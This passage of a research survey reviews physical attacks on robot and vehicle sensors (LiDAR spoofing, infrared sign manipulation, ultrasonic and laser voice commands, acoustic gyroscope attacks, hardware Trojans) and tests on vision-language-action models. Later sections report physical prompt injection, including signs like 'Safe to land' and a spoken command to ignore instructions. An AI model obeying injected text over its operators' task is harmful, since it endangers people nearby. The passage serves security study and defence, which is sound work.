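*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first physical attack of this kind on a LiDAR-equipped robot travelling a long distance. ("SLAM" stands for simultaneous localization and mapping.) Such attacks had mostly worked in places with few distinctive shapes for the program to compare. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) extended them to city streets and building interiors by using moving false walls. In simulations with three positioning programs, the new attack caused an error of at least three metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary false wall. The researchers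 cite an estimate that even a 29-centimetre error may be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

Nagata and colleagues' attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in their physical test, but each success rate came from running the software 100 times with different random starting values, not from 100 separate laser attacks. They tested it indoors, on a VLP-16 and an inertial sensor on a robot-like rig, and note that it may be less effective against newer LiDARs. If the attack did succeed against a working robot, the robot's overseer would face the same problem as the survey drone's operator.

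*ATLAS* (2026) is a benchmark that simulates injection and removal to compare perception programs, without attacking a physical sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attempt to recover the scene from the sensor's fuller signal when jamming has left the point cloud close to random noise. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated interfering with a LiDAR electromagnetically instead of with lasers.

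### Cameras that record infrared

An infrared attack on a camera usually aims to change how a program reads something that people can also see, such as a traffic sign. It works only if the camera lacks an effective infrared filter. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit et al., 2025) reports that many modern vehicles have no such filter because filters add cost, reduce vision in low light and make lane markings harder to detect.

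Earlier researchers had used infrared lamps to imitate traffic signals and infrared lasers to disrupt sign recognition. Zimmer and colleagues write that attackers could use these methods to make a program misread a sign but could not choose what it would read instead. Their method projects an infrared pattern onto the sign to produce a chosen error, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. In physical tests, including some from a car moving at up to 30 km/h, its success rate reached 100% under the best conditions. The tests measured the output of sign-recognition programs, not the behaviour of a self-driving car.

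The method also assumes that the attacker can submit images to the target program and see its confidence in each answer. A car with a good map might detect that a sign was wrong. Zimmer and colleagues respond that maps are often missing or out of date, for example at roadworks, and that a car that reads a 20 km/h sign where its map lists 80 km/h will probably brake anyway.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) wanted an attack that someone could switch on for one vehicle and off for the next. They mounted a spinning infrared display in front of a traffic sign and tested it on two kinds of sign, with 12 image-recognition models and at distances of up to 20 metres. They report high success rates, but the attack is limited to dawn or night because a typical camera's exposure in daylight is too short to capture the whole pattern as the display turns. Like the tests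 with projected patterns, this one covered cameras and perception programs.

Both teams describe their attacks as invisible to people, but their success rates measure how often programs made errors, not whether people noticed the attacks. Although the light may be invisible, the display is a physical object fixed to a road sign. Kühr and colleagues say it looks transparent as it spins, though a passer-by might still notice it, particularly up close.

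A remote supervisor may be able to notice infrared light on a stop sign that looks ordinary to someone standing beside it. An unfiltered camera records near-infrared light as red, purple or magenta, so its image may show a strange coloured patch. The supervisor would need to see that image, not just a label reading "speed limit 50", before the car passed the sign.

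## Laboratory tests with sound and electromagnetic interference

Sound and radio interference usually enter a machine through unintended routes, whereas infrared attacks on a LiDAR use the kind of signal it was designed to measure. Sound can make a microphone record words that nobody in the room heard, make a drone fall, or blur the picture from a steady camera. Radio waves can change a reading while it is still a voltage in a wire. Because these attacks depend on small imperfections in the hardware, researchers have had to test sensors model by model.

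### Microphones and ultrasound

Robots and phones that take spoken commands mostly use tiny microphones on silicon chips. Changes in air pressure bend a thin membrane next to a fixed plate, and the changing gap between them produces an electrical signal. The device then filters out frequencies above the range of human hearing, so in theory ultrasound never reaches the speech recogniser.

Ultrasound gets through because the microphone distorts it before the filter can act. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, used the squared term in the microphone's response to hide voice commands. If the input contains two ultrasonic tones with frequencies *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, squaring it multiplies the tones together, and

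2 cos(2π*f*<sub>1</sub>*t*) cos(2π*f*<sub>2</sub>*t*) = cos(2π(*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>)*t*) + cos(2π(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>)*t*)

The right-hand side contains a new tone at the difference between the two frequencies. People can't hear either of the original tones, but the new tone can fall within the range of speech, which the filter lets through. A more complex ultrasonic signal can leave a whole spoken command in the recording in the same way.

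Engineers already knew that amplifiers distort ultrasound signals like this, but not whether microphones do. Zhang and colleagues tested a chip microphone and an older type taken from a headphone, and both turned ultrasound into an audible test tone. They then tried hidden commands on 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa. With these commands, they started a video call on an iPhone, put a phone into airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. Each kind of attack worked on at least one of the speech systems, but not necessarily on all of them.

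The early demonstrations worked only at short range. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a parallel study, reports success in every attempt on an Android phone three metres away and in 80% of attempts on an Amazon Echo two metres away. Playing the ultrasound louder extends the range, but *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that it also makes the attack easier to notice. A loudspeaker distorts sound much as a microphone does, so at high volume the hidden command becomes audible. Other researchers reached 7.6 metres with more elaborate equipment, but this leakage prevented them from going further.

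A person nearby could notice a smart speaker responding to a silent command, because the device usually lights up when it recognises its wake word and may answer aloud. By then, however, it has already accepted the order. At the time of the study, the Echo accepted its wake word from anyone. Siri checked for its owner's voice, but only in the wake phrase, and systems of this kind typically accepted the command that followed from anyone.

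### Light that a microphone records as sound

Sugawara and colleagues sent commands much further by aiming a laser at a microphone's opening and varying the laser's brightness in step with a recording. The microphone registered the changes in light as sound. They controlled a device from the far end of a 110-metre corridor, the longest distance they could use safely. The method also worked between buildings and through closed windows.

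The attacker needs a clear line of sight and has to hit a very small target with the laser. But owners of voice-controlled devices tend to rely on walls and closed windows to keep strangers from giving commands, and light passes through windows. Someone in the room might notice the spot a visible laser makes on the device, but they could not see an infrared one.

The researchers used commands sent this way to unlock front doors, open garage doors, and unlock and start cars linked to the owner's account. The attacks depended on weak identity checks as well as on the microphone. Many of the systems required no proof of identity, and some that required a PIN allowed repeated guesses. A properly protected code would have kept a door shut even though the microphone had recorded the command. The researchers informed the manufacturers, including Google, Amazon, Apple, Ford and Tesla, before publishing.

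### Sound that shakes a gyroscope

In a common type of accelerometer, the microscopic weight that lags behind sits on springs, and the distance *d* by which it lags gives the size of the acceleration:

*a* = *kd*/*m*

where *k* is the stiffness of the springs and *m* the mass of the weight. Anything else that moves the weight produces a reading too. Sound pushes on it many times a second, normally far too weakly to matter. But a weight on a spring has a natural rhythm, and pushes that match the rhythm add up, as they do on a child's swing. Engineers call this resonance. Gyroscopes, which contain vibrating parts, have it as well.

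In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues investigated whether resonance could bring down a drone. They first played single tones to 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers. Seven types resonated, and some of their readings fluctuated up to 31 times as much as normal even though the chips were standing still. The other eight showed no effect, but the manufacturers' data sheets list a resonance for five of them, so the researchers may have missed it.

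The team then built two drones, each with a type of gyroscope that had resonated, and fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above the sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The other kept flying normally. Its gyroscope responded to the sound only on the axis that measures heading, and the drone had a magnetometer, an electronic compass, which also measured heading.

The flight software on the drone that crashed compared the measured rotation with the pilot's command and also reacted to how quickly the measurements changed. When the gyroscope's readings swung wildly, these corrections overwhelmed the command, and the rotors jumped between their minimum and maximum speeds. This controller did not withstand the rapid oscillations, although Xiao and colleagues are right that flight controllers withstand most of them. In a flight that the team recorded in detail, the drone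 dropped as soon as the sound began, even though the pilot kept the throttle set to climb, and it rose again after the sound stopped. The pilot could see that something was wrong and was already giving the right command.

The tone that caused the crashes was well within the range of human hearing. Someone nearby could have heard it if the rotors did not drown it out, but might not have connected it with the crash. The gyroscope in the other drone resonated at ultrasonic frequencies. Son and colleagues calculated that a much louder source might work from about 37 metres away, but they did not test this in flight, partly because it is hard to aim sound at a moving drone.

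### Choosing a false reading

Making a gyroscope's output fluctuate wildly is closer to jamming than to spoofing. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT* (2017), wanted to control what an accelerometer reported. They modelled the reading as

*ŝ*(*t*) = *s*(*t*) + *A*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>a</sub>(*t*)

where *s* is the true acceleration, *s*<sub>a</sub> the false acceleration due to sound, and *A*<sub>1</sub> a factor for how strongly the sound moves the weight, which is largest at resonance. To check this, they shook an accelerometer on a vibrating platform while playing sound from a speaker that hung above it, so that the speaker's own vibrations would not reach the sensor through the platform. The output was the sum of the two signals, as the model predicted.

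The sound makes the reading vary very quickly, and the sensor's filter is supposed to remove such rapid changes. Trippel and colleagues identified two faults that let the false signal survive. In some sensors, the filter lets part of the vibration through to the converter, which takes its measurements too far apart to follow it and records a slower wave that does not exist. (Wagon wheels in old films seem to turn slowly backwards for the same reason.)

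In other sensors, the vibration is too strong for the amplifier, which cuts off the peaks of the signal. If the amplifier cuts more from one side than the other, the signal's average is no longer zero. The filter then removes the vibration but leaves the average, and the sensor reports a steady acceleration in one direction. Trippel and colleagues compare this false reading to the reading of a chip on a launching rocket.

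The researchers tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Fifteen had the filter fault and 13 had the amplifier fault. They also used a cheap speaker to make a Fitbit fitness tracker count 3,000 false steps an hour. In another test, a phone played a music file that shook its own accelerometer. An app that used the accelerometer to steer a toy car then drove the car as the researchers wanted. The phone's owner would have heard the music but would have had no reason to think it was steering anything.

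Controlling a sensor inside a finished product is harder than controlling one on a laboratory bench. Tu, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) that few attacks had effectively controlled inertial sensors in real systems, and that earlier methods had ignored practical complications such as small drifts in the converter's timing. They set out to overcome these problems. Jeong, Kim and colleagues worked on recovering the true readings during an attack in *Un-Rocking Drones* (2023).

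### Blurring a steady camera

Many cameras have a stabiliser that shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished image to cancel the movements that inertial sensors register. If the sensors register a movement that never happened, the correction blurs the picture.

Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, used this to mislead programs that detect objects. The right blur can smear a car's outline until the detector misses it, or make the detector label an empty patch of road as a person. In simulations, the team applied calculated blurs to 400 road images from two driving datasets and tested five detectors. They could always hide an object. They created a false road object of any kind in 87.9% of attempts overall, but producing a particular kind was less reliable. A false car appeared in 58% to 91% of attempts, depending on the detector and dataset, and a false stop sign in at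 most 16.5%.

For a physical test, they mounted a Samsung phone in a car and placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from it. The phone served as the car's camera but did not control the car. They drove through a city at 20 to 30 km/h and recorded 12 five-second videos in four kinds of place. Hiding an object worked 98.3% of the time, creating one 43.7% and changing one into another 43.1%. These percentages come from 1,800 images, but successive images in a video are nearly alike, so they provide less evidence than 1,800 independent images would.

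A remote supervisor watching the video could see the blur, and would usually find nothing in it that resembled the false object. But vehicles shake, so a few seconds of blur might not seem worth investigating. If the display showed only the detected objects, the supervisor would not see the blur at all.

Sound may also affect cameras without stabilisers. In *Poltergeist*, the sound acted on the inertial sensors, whereas Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, used audible sound to shake the camera itself. They filmed 100 photographs on a monitor with a webcam that had no stabiliser, and at the most effective pitches the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. In one example, the detector labelled a traffic light as a person. They write that low sounds travel further than ultrasound and could therefore work at long range, but their experiment could not test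 this because they had bolted the webcam to the speaker.

### Wires that act as antennas

A radio wave drives a small current in any metal it passes, so the wires and metal tracks inside a sensor act as unintended antennas. Xiao and colleagues note that the effect is strongest when a wire is about a quarter of a wavelength long. Amplifiers and converters can turn the resulting rapidly changing voltage into a slower one that resembles a real measurement, much as a microphone turns ultrasound into speech.

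*Ghost Talk*, a 2013 study by Foo Kune and colleagues, is the experiment with implanted heart devices that later reviewers classified in different ways. According to Son and colleagues, the researchers induced false waveforms in the wire between the sensor and the converter, not in the sensor. The implants could then withhold the pulses that pace the heart, or deliver a shock for a dangerous rhythm that the patient did not have. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that the study also altered the sound recorded by a microphone.

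Since then, researchers have found unintended antennas in many other places. Xiao and colleagues list sensing elements, amplifier wiring, converters and communication cables, though in some of these cases the aim was to pick up leaking information rather than to change a reading. On a touchscreen, interference can produce a touch that nobody made. LiDARs also contain wiring, so Jin and colleagues could study electromagnetic interference with them in *PhantomLiDAR*. Interference that enters the cable between a sensor and the main computer affects the data after the measurement, so even a sensor that resisted sound and light perfectly would offer no protection.

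Radar spoofing also uses radio waves, but the false echo is an in-band signal that enters through the antenna the radar uses to receive real echoes. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen describe false echoes aimed at radar, LiDAR and sonar as a race against the true reflection, because the false echo has to arrive first to make an object appear closer than it is. Car parking sensors work similarly with ultrasound, and Sugawara and colleagues cite a study that used sound both to overwhelm them and to make them report false distances. The driver cannot perceive the true or false echoes from either radar or ultrasound.

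### Sensors altered before delivery

All of these attacks exploit accidental weaknesses, which vary from one model to the next. Someone with access to the supply chain, such as a designer, manufacturer or repairer, could instead add a weakness on purpose. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied sensors with a "hardware Trojan", a hidden change to the circuit that has no noticeable effect until a particular outside signal arrives. The signal can be light, sound, ultrasound or a radio wave, and the attacker needs no access to the machine's software.

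The researchers altered 14 sensors, including microphones and sensors for light, temperature, tilt and pressure. The trigger worked in 82% to 100% of attempts, depending on the sensor. Without it, the readings stayed within 3% of those from an unaltered sensor, so routine tests would probably not reveal the change. An altered presence detector at an office doorway, for instance, registered all 47 people who passed in four hours. When the researchers sent the trigger to a commercial intrusion alarm with the same kind of sensor, they could make it miss a person or report one who was not there.

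The alterations also made known attacks more powerful. Radio interference changed the reading of an ordinary temperature sensor by −2.2 to +5.6 °C, and that of an altered one by −11.6 to +27.1 °C. Ultrasound could silence one type of microphone from half a metre away before the alteration and from 5.1 metres after it. On another microphone, the same ultrasound produced only noise before the alteration and a usable voice command after it. In a real car, a command sent this way opened a door.

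Some of the altered sensors keep giving a false reading after the signal stops, until someone resets the device. An overseer who arrived a minute later would find the sensor still wrong and nothing in the surroundings to explain it. This makes the fault harder to diagnose than the one in the drone that recovered once the sound stopped.

The most alarming result comes from a simulation in which Wang and colleagues connected a real brake-pressure sensor to a virtual car. With the Trojan active, the sensor reported no pressure, and the car failed to brake and hit an obstacle. They built most of the altered sensors as laboratory prototypes on circuit boards, but made one small enough to fit into a microphone module. The study shows that such sensors can work, but not that anyone has put one into a product.

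### How practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks by how much the attacker needs to know about the sensor, how far the attack has reached, what the equipment costs and how easy it is to carry. The table simplifies their ratings for four groups of attacks. Its figure for the reach of laser attacks on microphones comes from Sugawara and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues list only 25 metres for that study.

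| Attack | Knowledge of the sensor | Reach | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | Little or none | Up to about 20 m | Mostly cheap; often portable, but less so at long range |
| Sound on inertial sensors | The model's resonance | Up to 7.7 m | Usually needs an amplifier, which makes it harder to carry |
| Laser light on microphones | The device's construction | Up to 110 m | Moderate cost; long range usually needs a fixed stand |
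| Radio waves through the air | How the wiring responds | Often 10 cm or less | Generally expensive and bulky |

The results in a table row do not always come from the same experiment. For example, the ultrasound attack that reached 20 metres did not necessarily use equipment that fits in a pocket. The ratings also leave out what an attacker would need to know about the rest of the machine.

Radio attacks perform worst, although Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote that electromagnetic attacks should in theory reach further than those using sound or light, since radio waves can cross long distances and pass through many materials. A short track on a circuit board is a poor antenna, so it picks up very little of the energy that reaches it. According to Xiao and colleagues, the attacker often has to line up the equipment precisely with the vulnerable part and must also know which signals that part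 picks up, usually from earlier tests on the same model.

Distance makes this more difficult. In open space, the radio power reaching a given area falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 10 metres away needs about 10,000 times as much power as one 10 centimetres away to have the same effect. More powerful equipment is larger and more expensive, and it can endanger the person using it. Better engineering may overcome some of these limits.

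Interference sent along a cable avoids much of this loss, and some demonstrations worked over more than 10 metres, but the attacker needs a cable that connects to the target.

### From a false reading to a failing machine

Laboratory tests are a good way to show that a sensor responds to a signal, because researchers can hold the chip still, switch the signal on and off, and repeat the test on several copies of the same model. If a gyroscope on a fixed stand reports violent rotation only while a tone is playing, the tone is almost certainly the cause. The tests with phones and smart speakers showed more than a sensor response, because a recorded command led to a real action, such as unlocking a door.

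There is much less evidence about machines that have to balance, steer or avoid people. The 2015 drone flights are the clearest test here of a robot losing control, but they involved only two home-built drones, one of which crashed, so they show almost nothing about drones in general. The difference between the two is still informative, because both had vulnerable gyroscopes and a list of vulnerable parts would have treated them alike. The outcome depended on which axis the sound affected and whether another sensor measured the same thing.

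Ma, Guo and colleagues argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) that the consequences also depend on what the machine is doing at the time. A false tilt reading might only make a drone wobble if it is high above a field, but might cause a collision if it is landing beside a person. A test on a single chip cannot show which would happen.

There is no good evidence about how often anyone has used these methods to do harm. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2019 that out-of-band attacks had taken place openly only in laboratories, though the research had already led national agencies to issue security advisories. Researchers also carried out the later experiments described here. However, a secret attack might well escape notice. Son and colleagues compare the false readings from their gyroscope to those from sudden shaking or rapidly changing wind, so an investigator who found them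 in the log of a crashed drone might attribute the crash to the weather.

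## Tests on robots controlled by AI models

When a drone crashes or a car fails to detect a pedestrian, engineers can often trace the failure to one false reading or one program. This is harder with the newest robots, because a vision-language-action model turns images directly into movements, with no separate object detector whose errors a researcher could count. The practical way to test a sensor attack is therefore to check whether the robot still finishes its task. Lu, Chen and colleagues ran this test on four models, first in simulation and then on a real robot arm, in *Phantom Menace*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI artificial intelligence conference.

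### Eight attacks on four models

The four models are OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast, all from 2024 and 2025. In each, encoders turn the images and the instruction into numbers, a language model combines them, and a decoder outputs how far to shift and turn the hand and whether to open or close the gripper. A speech recogniser first converts spoken instructions to text. An outsider can therefore send signals to the robot through its cameras and its microphone.

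Lu and colleagues chose eight attacks that other researchers had already demonstrated on single sensors. Six target cameras:

- Laser blinding floods the camera with light until it no longer registers the scene.
- Light projection throws a false image into the scene or onto the lens.
- A flickering laser draws coloured stripes across the picture, because the camera records an image row by row.
- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data link can destroy some rows, which leaves purple stripes.
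- The same kind of interference can also make the receiver join parts of different frames, which the researchers call truncation.
- Ultrasound misleads the image stabiliser, which then blurs the picture.

The other two target the microphone. One masks the spoken instruction with ultrasonic noise, and the other uses ultrasound or a laser to add words that nobody said.

Physical tests are slow, so the team moved from real sensors to simulation and back. They recorded what some attacks did to a physical sensor, took the patterns of others from the original papers, and reproduced them all in software. They ran the camera attacks at three strengths. They then tested the models on four sets of tasks in Libero, an open-source robot simulator. The sets varied the object positions, the objects themselves, the goal within an unchanged scene, and the task length.

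The team searched for effective settings in the simulator, then attacked a real robot arm that had one camera facing the table, another on the gripper, and a microphone. They had trained the models to pick up and place a block, using an hour of movements that a person had made by remote control.

### Results in simulation

OpenVLA was by far the most fragile model. The weakest blur cut its average success across the four task sets from 77% to 5%, while the other three models lost at most five percentage points. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the other models' use of several camera views. They also suggest that π0 and π0-fast may have memorised which movements go with which scenes, which would let them finish familiar tasks even when the image is poor.

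Performance fell most on long tasks. With the strongest laser stripes, OpenVLA-OFT still completed 95% of the tasks that varied only the objects' positions, but only 52% of the long ones. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), explains how such errors build up. A disturbed image changes the robot's movement, which changes what the camera sees next, so the robot then acts on an image affected by both the disturbance and its own earlier error.

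The voice attacks had less predictable effects. The team simulated a drowned-out instruction by giving the models no instruction. When one scene could serve several goals, every model's success rate fell to about 10% or less. But when the objects on the table suggested only one task, some models still performed it, and OpenVLA-OFT completed 98% of the tasks in one set. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a robot working smoothly has received its instructions.

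For the false command, the researchers added a sentence telling the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT's success fell to 2%, while π0-fast's average did not change. OpenVLA-OFT has an extra component that strengthens the instruction's influence on how the model processes the picture, which makes the model better at following instructions, including false ones.

### Results on the real arm

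The table shows each model's success in simulation, averaged over the four task sets, followed by its successes in ten trials on the real arm. For the camera attacks, the simulated figures are for the strongest setting.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77%; 5/10 | 97%; 8/10 | 94%; 10/10 | 86%; 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | 0%; 0/10 | 48%; 0/10 | 53%; 0/10 | 61%; 0/10 |
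| Light projection | 39%; 0/10 | 93%; 1/10 | 91%; 1/10 | 84%; 0/10 |
| Laser stripes | 6%; 0/10 | 83%; 0/10 | 76%; 3/10 | 78%; 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 46%; 0/10 | 96%; 0/10 | 93%; 6/10 | 84%; 0/10 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 2%; 0/10 | 66%; 0/10 | 76%; 0/10 | 76%; 0/10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0%; 0/10 | 45%; 0/10 | 61%; 1/10 | 68%; 0/10 |
| Drowned instruction | 0%; 0/10 | 62%; 7/10 | 18%; 0/10 | 38%; 3/10 |
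| False command | 47%; 3/10 | 2%; 0/10 | 78%; 9/10 | 86%; 9/10 |

None of the four models succeeded under laser blinding or electromagnetic truncation. They rarely succeeded under the other camera attacks, except that π0 succeeded six times with electromagnetic stripes and three times with laser stripes.

Lu and colleagues write that the physical results show "strong alignment" with the simulation, which is broadly fair for the microphone attacks. In both settings, the false command disabled OpenVLA-OFT and barely affected π0-fast, and drowning out the instruction did the least damage to OpenVLA-OFT. π0 fits less well, since the false command cut its average success rate from 94% to 78% in simulation but made it fail only one trial in ten on the arm.

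For the camera attacks, the claim holds only in the sense that attacks that did harm in simulation also did harm on the arm. Projected images and both kinds of stripe had seemed relatively mild in simulation. With electromagnetic stripes, OpenVLA-OFT fell from eight successes to none on the arm and π0-fast fell from ten to none, although in simulation the two models had kept average success rates of 96% and 84%.

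Ten trials per cell is very few, but chance cannot explain a gap this large. OpenVLA-OFT's lowest simulated score with the strongest electromagnetic stripes, across all task sets, was 90%. If it had the same true success rate on the arm, the probability of ten failures in a row would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. OpenVLA's smaller drop, from five successes to three after the false command, could easily be chance. Even a robot with a true success rate of 26% would fail every trial in about one in 20 sets of ten trials.

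The paper does not explain the gap. The physical attacks may have been stronger than the simulated ones, since the two have no common scale. The models had also learned the physical task from only an hour of demonstrations, which may have left them less able to handle unfamiliar images. In either case, the simulation understated the risk. A manufacturer that relied on it would have concluded that electromagnetic stripes hardly mattered to π0-fast, when in the physical tests they stopped it every time. The physical results come from one arm and one simple task, so they do not show how often other robots would fail.

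### Failing at a task and doing harm

A robot can fail at a task without endangering anyone. An arm that obeys a false command to stay still scores zero, just like one that swings into its surroundings, but it is much less dangerous. Lu and colleagues saw four kinds of physical consequence, but do not report how often each happened: the gripper opened and dropped an object, or the arm hit something, picked up the wrong thing, or moved erratically.

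Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, object to studies that treat every malfunction as a safety problem. They base their own definition on ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work alongside people. The most serious violation can occur when a robot is using a dangerous tool, and it happens if

‖*x*<sub>robot</sub> − *x*<sub>human</sub>‖ ≤ *T*

that is, if the distance between the robot's hand and a person is no greater than a safety threshold *T*. The two lesser categories cover excessive speed and contact with forbidden objects.

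Huang and colleagues altered the camera input of two robot models, ACT and Baku, in nine scenarios. The attack caused the most serious kind of violation in 52% of cases on average, excessive speed in 67% and forbidden contact in 50%. They also ran experiments on a physical robot. Their method calculates a separate change for each video frame, which requires much finer control than an attacker has when shining a laser at a camera from across a room. The study is therefore good evidence that altered camera images can lead to dangerous movements, but weaker evidence that an outsider could alter the images in this way.

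### What people could notice

Lu and colleagues did not test whether people would notice any of the eight attacks. They call the attacks stealthy because an attacker can switch them on and off.

People can perceive some of the attacks. They can see an image projected onto a table, and may see a coloured laser if they are looking the right way. They cannot perceive electromagnetic interference or ultrasound, so someone standing beside the arm during one of those attacks would see it drop a block but notice nothing else unusual in the room.

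At the attack's strong settings, the picture from the robot's camera contains purple stripes, heavy blur or a scene whose parts no longer fit together. A remote supervisor watching the raw video may therefore have better evidence of the attack than a person in the room, but might blame a loose cable or a bad connection. A supervisor who watches the arm through a separate camera, or sees only a progress bar, would miss this evidence.

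People also cannot reliably judge how well a robot will cope with an image from how bad the image looks. The weakest simulated blur ruined OpenVLA's performance but hardly affected the other models, so a supervisor who had learned to ignore slight blur with one robot could badly misjudge its effect on another.

The voice attacks do not change the picture, but a false command may appear in the speech recogniser's transcript as a sentence that nobody in the room said. An overseer could catch it there only if the display shows the transcript and they read it before the robot acts.

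### Signs that a robot takes as orders

A misleading sign poses almost the opposite problem, because a person can see it but may not realise that it is an attack. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied signs as a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips text into an AI model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, put the text in front of the robot's camera. The camera works normally, and the model reads the words correctly but wrongly lets them influence what it does.

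The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5, both now well behind the leading models. These are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. In the tested systems, the model chooses an action such as "stop" or "proceed", and other software carries it out. The three tasks were choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, driving a car, and finding a particular police car from the air.

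The researchers also recorded how often the models gave the attacker's preferred answer when there was no sign. The table shows the results for images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Job | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a drone | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

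The sign caused nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes. InternVL often made the same mistake without the sign, so the sign raised its rate in the driving test by only 18 points, to 51%. In a separate simulation of a complete drone flight, the drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign. When the roof covered in debris had a "Safe to land" sign, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

The team also printed signs and tested them with a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o wrongly chose to keep driving 4% of the time without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign placed to one side. For InternVL, the three rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. The researchers calculated these rates from photographs taken under different conditions, so the rates measure wrong decisions rather than collisions.

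In one of these tests, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle and the sign, and included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision. GPT-4o still chose to go forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. An overseer who read the explanation in time could have spotted the error and its cause. But after a false satellite signal, the log may contain only plausible positions, which would give an overseer no evidence of the error.

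A passer-by might read "Safe to land" on a roof and think it odd, or take it for an instruction to pilots. People who read a sign also can't tell from it whether the robot will obey. In one driving example, GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept the same word. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, and fewer people in an English-speaking area would understand the Chinese and Spanish ones.

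Burbano and colleagues did not test whether people notice or understand the signs. In a January 2026 UC Santa Cruz article, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the computer scientist Alvaro Cardenas says the team is still studying human detection of the signs. The article gives the success rate for drone landing as 68.1% instead of the paper's 72.8%, a difference too small to affect the conclusion.

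Liu and colleagues separate such signs from attacks that corrupt a sensor's signal, because the two need different remedies. A robot that already reads the sign correctly needs a way to judge whose words may change its behaviour, not a better camera. This is hard in public places, where a road worker holding up a sign has the right to direct a self-driving car that has never encountered that worker.

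*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) investigates the same weakness, using malicious instructions placed in a robot's surroundings. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that needs no access to the model's internal workings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) considers smart glasses, whose wearer acts on the model's description of the scene. An attack could be especially serious for a blind wearer, who cannot check the description by looking.

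### How much evidence concerns complete robots

A survey by Liu and colleagues collected 58 studies, up to 15 August 2026, of attacks on robots and similar agents that use large AI models, or on closely related systems. Thirty date from 2026. Half involve perception, but most of these concern altered images, printed patterns, misleading text or hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. The survey's table lists only *Phantom Menace* as injecting physical signals into sensors. The nearest other entry is perhaps RIPA, which used text, speech and LiDAR data to feed malicious content to robots controlled by language models.

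Simulation is the most common test setting even within the perception group. Eight of its 29 studies list a real robot among their test settings, though several others mention physical tests of some kind. Liu and colleagues caution that their collection may be incomplete and that the number of papers on an attack reflects researchers' interest, not how likely anyone is to use it.

They also recommend reporting separately how often an attack changes a robot's plan and how often it changes the physical outcome. Most of the CHAI results concern changes to the plan, while *Phantom Menace* measured whether the robot completed its task. They want researchers to report stealth as well, using measures such as the size of the disturbance and how often a detector catches it, but they do not call for tests with human observers.

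Broader surveys rely even more on tests of separate parts. For example, the table of attacks on visual perception in Li and colleagues' survey lists targets such as object detectors, trackers and image encoders. Li and colleagues call the fragility of systems that combine several senses an overlooked problem.

Feng and colleagues argue that false LiDAR, inertial or satellite signals would enter a vision-language-action model as corrupted data, and could make it detect objects that are not there or miss real hazards. This is plausible, but they assembled their examples from published experiments and did not test a whole chain from false signal to detection error. *Phantom Menace* attacked only cameras and microphones, so it does not test this claim.

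The collection by Liu and colleagues also contains no physical sensor attack on any robot model newer than the four in *Phantom Menace*, and it ends before Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. Newer models may cope better with a damaged image, as OpenVLA-OFT did in simulation compared with OpenVLA. But more capable models can also be easier to attack. OpenVLA-OFT followed instructions more closely than OpenVLA, and a false instruction misled it more easily. Burbano and colleagues likewise suggest that their signs carried over to new images better with GPT-4o than with InternVL because GPT-4o read them better.

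## False satellite navigation signals in staged tests and in the field

Researchers staged nearly all the known attacks on LiDARs, microphones and gyroscopes. But armed forces interfere with satellite navigation every day, and hundreds of airliners a day fly through the interference. This has produced records of what happens outside the laboratory, though most concern aircraft and ships with people on board.

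### Why a receiver accepts a counterfeit

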